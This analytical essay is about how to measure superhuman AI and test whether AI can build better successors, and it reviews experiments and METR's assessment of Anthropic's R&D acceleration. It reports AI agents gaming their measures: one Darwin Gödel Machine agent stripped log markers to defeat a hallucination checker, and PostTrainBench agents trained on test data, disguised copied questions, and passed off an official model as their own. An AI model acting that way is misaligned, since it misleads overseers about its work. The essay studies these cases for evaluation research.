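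Percentiles are easy to understand and need only an ordinal scale, but they require a large human sample, because the top 1% of a group of 189 is about two people.

Human percentiles can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone. In early 2017, a version of AlphaGo called Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Both are better than every human Go player, so a larger sample of people wouldn't separate them.

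Scales that count how few people succeed have the same limit. If one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, only one of the about 8 billion people alive could answer a question just below level 11. The formula still produces higher levels, but they don't describe any group of people. The evidence ends much sooner, because the rubrics stop at "5+" and Zhou and colleagues had few questions hard enough for their best models.

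### Elo ratings

Go players can be compared beyond the human range because AI systems can play each other. An Elo rating turns the results into a scale. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, so E = 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99.

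The formula can also convert a match score into a rating lead. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 result against Master implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 360 points. AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, but that score sets no upper limit on the lead. A player 600 points ahead would win 100 games in a row only about 5% of the time, so the lead was probably larger than that. To measure bigger gaps, testers need a chain of opponents of intermediate strength.

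Comparing the ratings of people and programs also requires games between the two groups. Chess federations rate people from games against people, whereas the usual lists for chess programs rate them from games against other programs, often with different time limits. Only differences between ratings on the same list are meaningful, so a program rated 3,600 on one list isn't necessarily 750 points better than a world champion rated 2,850 on the other.

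A single rating can also hide a weakness that an opponent can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo.

Most cognitive work has no rules that decide who won. The Arena leaderboard instead ranks models by showing people two models' answers and asking which is better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic's best model 1,503 points and DeepSeek's 1,424 as of March 2026, a gap that predicts voters will prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. No people compete against the models, so the leaderboard has no human score to compare them with. It also can't measure improvements that voters don't notice. If one model's answers are right and another's are subtly wrong, but both look equally good, the two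 models get the same rating.

### Problems nobody has solved

Solving a problem that everyone else has failed to solve is direct evidence of exceeding people at something. This measure works without an opponent or a human sample, but it requires a way to check the answer that is much easier than finding it.

Mathematics often provides one. People can translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a Lean proof proposed for a conjecture about quantum computing, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in one batch. They call some other results only "candidate" refutations of a well-known hypothesis in computer science. Even when a proof passes the checker, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches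 the original problem.

An unsolved problem isn't always hard. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of which may have had little serious attention. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, which was useful but showed skill at searching the literature rather than at solving the problems.

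The number of problems solved also means little without the number attempted. An AI that solves 5 of the 10 problems it tries is very different from one that solves 5 of 1,000, especially if people pick out the good answers afterwards. A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance, record every attempt and estimate how much time experts had already spent on each problem.

Even then, the result covers only problems with checkable answers, so it can show only that an AI is narrowly superhuman.

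### Speed and cost at equal quality

Time and money have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that an AI is ten times faster or cheaper than a person. The comparison needs a standard of quality that both can meet and a measurement of how long people take to meet it. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI ported to another programming language in under two weeks. That is over 35,000 lines a day, but we can't express it as a multiple of human speed without knowing how long a human team would take to do the job equally well.

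A cost comparison must also include failed attempts and checking. Suppose a specialist charges $800 for a task. An AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $40 on average, and the AI is 20 times cheaper. If a person must also spend $100 checking each attempt, each success costs ($20 + $100) / 0.5 = $240, and the AI is only 3.3 times cheaper.

These multiples can rise without any gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. For the underlying computing cost, they use a more cautious factor of 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years, with an AI no more capable than today's.

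Cost also can't measure how capable an AI is when it does things no person can do at any price. Cost matters more for the "labour explosion" that Ord describes, which depends on how many AI researchers can be run on the same budget.

### Multiples of the gap between people

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the differences between people as a ruler. In its definition of superintelligence, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If m is the median professional's score and b is the best person's, the AI has to reach:

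b + 2 × (b − m)

If the median professional chess player has an Elo rating of 2,500 and the best has 2,850, a threshold set above the best player by twice the gap between them is 3,550. Unlike a percentile, this threshold specifies how far above people a system has to be. Setting it requires a distribution of human scores and, because it compares differences, an interval scale.

The choice of scale can change the answer completely. Suppose the median professional takes eight hours to do a task and the best takes two:

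| Scale | Median | Best | Threshold for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per eight-hour day | 1 | 4 | 10 tasks a day |
| Doublings of the median's speed | 0 | 2 | 6 doublings, or 64 tasks a day |
| Hours saved from a ten-hour allowance | 2 | 8 | 20 hours saved, which is impossible |

The same AI could be superintelligent on the first scale and well short of superintelligent on the second. Test percentages fail in the same way as the last row. If the median professional scores 60% and the best scores 90%, the AI would need 150% to count as superintelligent.

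The threshold for the AI also depends on the size of the profession. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million is about 4.9. The AI's threshold is three times the best person's distance from the median, so it rises from about 9.7 to 14.6 standard deviations just because more people do the job.

### Outperforming an organisation

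For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligent AI has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so on virtually all tasks. It also has to be at least about ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, the AI would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in a year or less.

The comparison group is limited to technology available at a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the group could use any technology, it could in principle build a superintelligence and have that do the work, so no AI could ever outperform the group.

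Nobody can run this comparison, because it would cost billions of dollars and the experts would have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Historical achievements are a poor substitute, since current models have read about the results and real research fields are much less coordinated than the imaginary group. The definition describes a level of ability clearly enough for discussion, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it.

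Genewein and colleagues' definition can also give a different answer from the one based on gaps between people, because it counts millions of copies working together as one system. A labour explosion might therefore produce superintelligence in their sense even if no single copy was better than the best person. Anyone who predicts "superintelligence" has to say whether they mean one AI or all of its copies together.

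Genewein and colleagues also consider a practical test, comparing the AI working alone with the same AI helped by a large group of people. If the two do virtually equally well, the people add nothing. They reject this as a definition because it might be much harder to meet, and because people would still be needed to decide which results are worthwhile. The result would also depend on how good the people were at working with the AI. Researchers could still use the test to find out which parts of AI research continue to need people.

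### When people can neither write nor grade the test

People already struggle to grade some tests, even when people wrote the questions and supplied the answers. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag questions whose official answers looked wrong, and a computer scientist reviewed 50 of those it was most confident about. The reviewer agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in the other 62%.

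Testers can sometimes write a question that they couldn't solve themselves. For example, they can use a program to multiply two very large prime numbers, then ask an AI to recover the primes from the product. Finding the primes may be beyond anyone, but checking them takes one multiplication. This method works only for problems that someone can construct by starting from the answer, which excludes most research.

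AI systems can grade other work. Zhou and colleagues used two models to mark answers, dropped the roughly 12% of questions on which the models disagreed, and found that 98 of 100 sampled marks were correct. But people could check that sample because they understood the answers. On harder work, two models trained on similar data might agree on a wrong mark, and people would be unable to tell it from a correct one.

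Judging a design by its results avoids some of this. If an AI proposes a training method that nobody understands, engineers can still train a model with it and see whether the model reaches the same test scores with less compute. But they need tests on which better models still score higher than worse ones.

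## Testing whether an AI has built a better AI

A system can outscore the AI that designed it without being any better. It may have been lucky or used more compute, or people may have done the important work. A convincing test has to rule out these explanations and also show that the process can continue, so it has to meet five conditions:

1. *Unseen tasks*: the successor beats its designer on tasks that played no part in the design process.
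2. *Equal compute*: both systems get the same compute for each task and, if the successor is a newly trained model, similar amounts for training.
3. *Several generations*: the successor builds a better system in turn, and so do the systems after it.
4. *A record of human work*: researchers write down everything people supplied, from the starting code to corrections along the way.
5. *A better designer*: the successor is better than its designer at designing AI.

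The successor claim needs unseen tasks, equal compute and a record of human work. The compounding claim needs all five.

Luck can make a new design look better than it is, because an AI usually tries many designs and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of solving any given task, and it makes 80 variants of itself with the same chance. If researchers test every variant on 50 tasks, the best one will typically score about 46% on those tasks, but it would score only about 30% on new ones.

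Extra compute can be even more misleading. An agent that solves 30% of tasks in one attempt would solve 66% (1 − 0.7³) if it made three independent attempts and could tell which one had worked.

To test whether the successor is a better designer, researchers can have both systems improve the same program on the same budget, then compare the results. In Chalmers's notation, this measures G′ rather than G. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about AI agents for robots and other physical systems, similarly calls a gain self-improvement only if it is measured against a "control lineage", a separate line of versions.

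AI systems can also differ in how much of the improvement process they take over. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a five-level classification that researchers in China posted in September 2026. At the lower levels, people still lead most of the development. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* appears to describe the same scale, which it says runs from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. An AI could therefore be very good at carrying out improvements while people still decide how it should look for them.

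### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which is the quantity it should maximise.
2. One part of its program works on its tasks while another part searches for proofs.
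3. The search looks for a proof that rewriting the code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the code and continuing to search.
4. If the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from accepting a small improvement when the expected benefit of waiting is greater. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. However, the proof is only as good as the formal description, and some beneficial changes may have no proof.

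In practice, no one can prove that a change to a real AI system will improve it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool could confuse an agent whose model learned to work differently, even if it seems certain to help. Nobody can derive the effect from the code, so the researchers tested each change. Testing makes self-modification practical, but a good result is only evidence about tasks like the ones in the test.

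### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a fixed language model. Its search works like this:

1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files.
2. A program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
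4. The program tests the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Any agent that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this on each of two coding tests, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes, and its weights stayed frozen. The agents became able to edit single lines, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

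| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The 30-point rise on SWE-bench, where the best agents faced 200 tasks, is too large to be luck, but luck probably inflated some of the scores. The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 16.5 on the full test. The best evidence of improvement on unseen tasks is that an agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot. An agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which is small enough to be chance.

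The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because an agent that makes several attempts and picks the best uses more compute. Some of the improvement may therefore be what an agent would gain just from trying a task three times.

Some evidence suggests that the evolved agents were also better designers. In a separate run where the starting agent wrote every new version, progress soon tapered off, whereas it continued when the evolved agents did the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with "clade-level metaproductivity", which is based on an agent together with its descendants rather than on the agent's own score.

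The Darwin Gödel Machine produced several generations of better coding agents, but no better models. It couldn't improve its own search because people had fixed the rules for choosing parent agents and for deciding which agents to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the modification procedure.

It also produced a clear case of an AI gaming its measure. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it had never run. They placed special markers in the logs whenever the agent used a tool, and a checking program looked for copies of them in the model's own text. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, which left the checker with nothing to find. Its instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the checking code was hidden from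 it. The best agent that hadn't cheated scored 1.67, so anyone choosing a successor by score alone would have kept the one that cheated.

### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved the training of the models it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Its targets included a set of kernels, the small programs that do the basic arithmetic of training on the chips. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made these kernels 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

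The bottleneck formula explains the difference between the two figures. If the kernels ran 1.23 times as fast, they took about 19% less time, so an overall saving of about 1% implies that they had taken up only about 5% of training time. The speedup contributed to a frontier model, which few other public experiments have done. But it made the same successor slightly faster to train, not more capable, and Google DeepMind didn't test whether the resulting Gemini model was better at finding such savings.

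Anthropic has each new model speed up the same training code. This compares successive models as designers, but only at one job. In May 2025, the best result was about 3 times the starting speed, just short of the 4 times that a skilled person reaches in four to eight hours. By April 2026, the best result was 52 times the starting speed.

Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains frontier models, so a 52-fold speed-up on this task doesn't mean Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times faster. Its gain there could still exceed AlphaEvolve's 1%, which came from an older system working on one component. The task also can't show how much AI contributed to the progress between Claude models, because people and AI built those models together.

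### Agents that train other models

Post-training is a better test of whether an AI can produce a more capable model, since it changes the weights. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, which has only had pre-training, and 10 hours on one high-end chip to raise the model's score on a chosen test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. The benchmark used four base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests.

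In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models to 18.1% with no training, so much of what the agents taught them may have been how to format an answer.

Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports these scores for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B:

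| Test | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.4% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.5% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

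GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap to the official version. That isn't directly comparable with the March average, which covered all four models. The agents had an advantage because they could train a separate model for each test, while the official version has to do everything. They also had a disadvantage because the official version's developers used thousands of hours of chip time.

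Agents sometimes broke the rules to get a higher score. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for violations and replaced the score of any flagged run with the base model's. The judge flagged 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for training on test questions or material derived from them. In one case the agent had renamed the functions in copied questions, which made them harder to spot. Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own work.

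Even an agent that doesn't cheat may fail to improve the model. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) describes training runs in which the error on the training data falls and every indicator looks healthy, but the finished model is no better than the one the agent started with.

In the largest well-documented attempt, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked independently, one reproducing the baseline and seven trying different kinds of change. Another agent then used the results to write the search plan for the next round.

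| Round | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model placed eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score in ways that barely affected the competition score. Under the plan for the fourth round, they were to accept a lower internal score if the competition score might rise, and the competition score did rise.

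Shi and colleagues consider this change of plan a discovery because the system noticed that its own measure had become misleading. But people had already written a rule that the competition score was authoritative, and had told the system to watch for gaps between the two scores. The agents' own contribution, which is useful, was to work out what to do about the gap.

The competition score guided the search, so it wasn't a held-out test of the result. People also supplied and checked the working training code, and every round started from that code instead of from the previous round's best model. Only the plan, including the recommended settings, carried over between rounds. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, so we don't know how often it would work. They also applied the system to models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with.

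In all of these experiments, a powerful AI trained a different and usually much smaller model. A company could post-train its next frontier model in the same way, but none of the experiments produced a model that beat its designer. Commercial examples have the same limitation. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card doesn't mention this help, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the work people still did.

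Some newer work studies whether models can become better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks and records agents' work on them. These records can then be used to build the skill into the model itself. *RSI-Prime* (2026) similarly uses complete training experiments to improve how agents run later ones. If such a model used its new skill to train its own successor, and that successor was even better at training models, the experiment would begin to test whether improvements compound.

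Scored against the five conditions, the main experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Beats its designer on unseen tasks | Equal compute | Several generations | Human work recorded | Better designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | yes, at coding | no | yes, with one frozen model | yes | some evidence |
| AlphaEvolve | no, cheaper training only | yes, the gain is saved compute | no | partly | not tested |
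| Anthropic's training-code task | not tested | not tested | yes, but people helped build each one | no | yes, at one task |
| PostTrainBench | no, trains smaller models | same limit for every agent | no | yes | not tested |
| A-Evolve-Training | no, trains a different model | not tested | no | mostly | not tested |

### When the task is a research question

Each of these experiments gave the AI a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, which had no such number. The experiment used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

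An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two resulting papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

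The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but problems began when an idea failed. On the question about tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. With about 110 hours left, instead of changing direction, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

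Feedback didn't help much. AI reviewers rejected the drafts round after round and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the failures recurred. This agent did use a real dataset, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

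Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They had no comparison group of people working for the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so the experiment shows that the agents missed a conference's standard, but not that a person would have met it in six days. Stronger models have come out since, but more time alone is unlikely to help an agent that stops early with money left and a string of rejections.

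### Work with and without a score

With a reliable score, an AI can make progress without much judgement about what is worth trying, because it can test many changes and keep the few that help. Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model, in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the improvement people had found, even with hints. By 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had listed a large automated search that beat the human baseline on a similar task.

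In open-ended research, someone has to decide what would count as progress. The agents in A-Evolve-Training and in the NeurIPS experiment both had evidence that their approach wasn't working. The A-Evolve-Training agents had a competition score to follow and a human-written rule to trust that score, and they changed course successfully. The NeurIPS agents had only critical reviews, so they had to work out which criticisms mattered and what to do instead.

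Agents can search too narrowly even when they know exactly which score to improve. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 post-training runs and finds that agents reliably carry out the strategy they have chosen and are limited mainly by other factors. In one run, Claude Code trained four versions of a model in four hours and raised its score on school mathematics from 10% to 65%, then kept adjusting the same method. On PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on training the model with worked examples, and only agents running on Claude models ever added reinforcement learning.

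How much this limits an AI designing its successor depends on how much of the work has a usable score. Work on kernels can be scored by speed, and much of post-training has a usable score too. Developers can create scores for other parts, for example by testing a new training method on small models, but then someone has to notice when results on small models stop predicting results on large ones. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

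If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. The NeurIPS experiment doesn't show whether they can, because every paper they reviewed was bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

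## Measuring how much AI speeds up work on its successors

Experiments with set tasks can't show how much difference AI makes inside a company that is building its next model. That difference can be expressed in two ways. *Uplift* is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. *Acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. A company can have a large uplift and hardly any acceleration if, for instance, its researchers write code five times faster but spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

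These are the main figures for three companies, starting with the ones that prove least about acceleration:

| Company | What the figure counts | Latest value | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code that AI generates | 50% (2026) | Alphabet, its parent company |
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Anthropic |
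| Anthropic | Staff members' estimates of their productivity, compared with having no AI | about 12 times (October 2026) | the staff, in informal polls |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of four to eight hours that agents complete | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Speed at which its internal capability index rises, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times (October 2026) | METR, from Anthropic's data |

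### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up work. An engineer might describe a change in detail, reject three attempts and accept the fourth. AI would have written 100% of the code, but the engineer may have saved no time.

The amount of code is slightly more informative, although Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. In research listed among METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

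Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a substantial uplift. Assuming each line of code is worth as much as before, he finds that coding agents give researchers an uplift above 2 under every standard economic model he tried.

The most common of these models, called Cobb–Douglas, shows why. It treats research output as

output = C^a × W^(1 − a)

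where C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work and a is the share of working time that goes into coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If they spend a third of their time coding, it doubles output.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, people who had spent half their time coding could at most double their useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can substitute for other work or that much of the extra code has little value. One reply to Kwa describes the second case, in which a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

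### Asking the people who use it

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

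METR then ran a second study with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR (2026) considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup because developers expected more from AI by then, and some avoided taking part or left out the tasks on which they thought it would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. The original trial therefore doesn't show whether today's tools slow people down, but it remains a strong reason to distrust self-reports.

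Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of people's work. The median answer was a factor of about 3 for speed but 1.4 to 2 for value. For example, a researcher may get ten extra charts ten times faster with AI, but might not have thought them worth making by hand.

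Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains with each generation of models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. The figure for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 4 times. By October, people using the most capable internal model reported a gain of about 12 times, which The Indian Express describes as double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

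Outside estimates for the early part of this period were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the spring. These figures are also judgements rather than measurements.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there was almost no public information about how Anthropic ran the survey behind the fourfold figure, or what "4x" meant. The post still counts careful surveys among the best available evidence, especially for models that outsiders can't use. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also objected to a survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and found that the report didn't adequately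 support its conclusion about AI research.

The 12-times figure has the same weaknesses. Infobae reports that it comes partly from quick polls on the company's Slack, and that METR called these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

### Counting the work that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index describes the division of labour more precisely than a share of code does. It rates work from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI does everything autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction under a person's oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at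 least as a collaborator, but no measured area had reached full autonomy.

The increase from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but it doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose the percentages refer to working time and the AI-led work now takes people no time. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so people would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead. The index is also hard to compare with measures at other companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

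OpenAI's success rates are better evidence in one respect, because they count tasks that agents completed. But they don't measure what share of all research those tasks make up, or how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Acceleration measures the result of all this work, which is why it proves more than any count of code or tasks. METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure it. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see:

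- scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past improvements in algorithms, data and the use of compute
- staff numbers, and who was responsible for which advances
- compute and spending on agents
- code output, staff surveys and documents about AI's autonomous contributions
- interviews with about 15 key employees

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

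METR's main measurement is the internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR describing this as about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

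These estimates depend heavily on which models and dates analysts use. In Anthropic's spring analysis of Mythos Preview, starting the faster period at Claude Opus 4.6 made the index's growth jump from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than a fourfold acceleration, but those two models were only two months apart. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next release, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. METR's estimate covers a full year and several newer models, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

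METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this number is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast in total, then 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Ruling out compute doesn't establish the 80% figure, because Anthropic might also have hired better researchers or had an unusually good run of ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

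AI contributed mainly by helping people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So a company can double its rate of progress while people still make the key advances.

Anthropic redacted parts of the full report, which is about 100 pages long, so readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster too.

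There are reasons both to trust METR's judgement and to be cautious about it. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access and free model use. Its staff disagreed about the evidence. But they seem to have changed their minds because of it, since the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under that separate arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

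### Could the acceleration be smaller than it looks?

METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks with easily checked answers. A company that invested more in reinforcement learning could therefore make the index rise faster without an equal gain in research ability.

Naam's reading of OpenAI's data somewhat supports this worry, because the index predicts far longer horizons than OpenAI's agents reliably manage in real research. But the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to explain as progress on benchmarks alone. The comparison begins in March 2026, so it can't show whether the agents improved faster than in earlier years. It also covers only OpenAI, so it can't directly contradict a finding about Anthropic.

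Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress were 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

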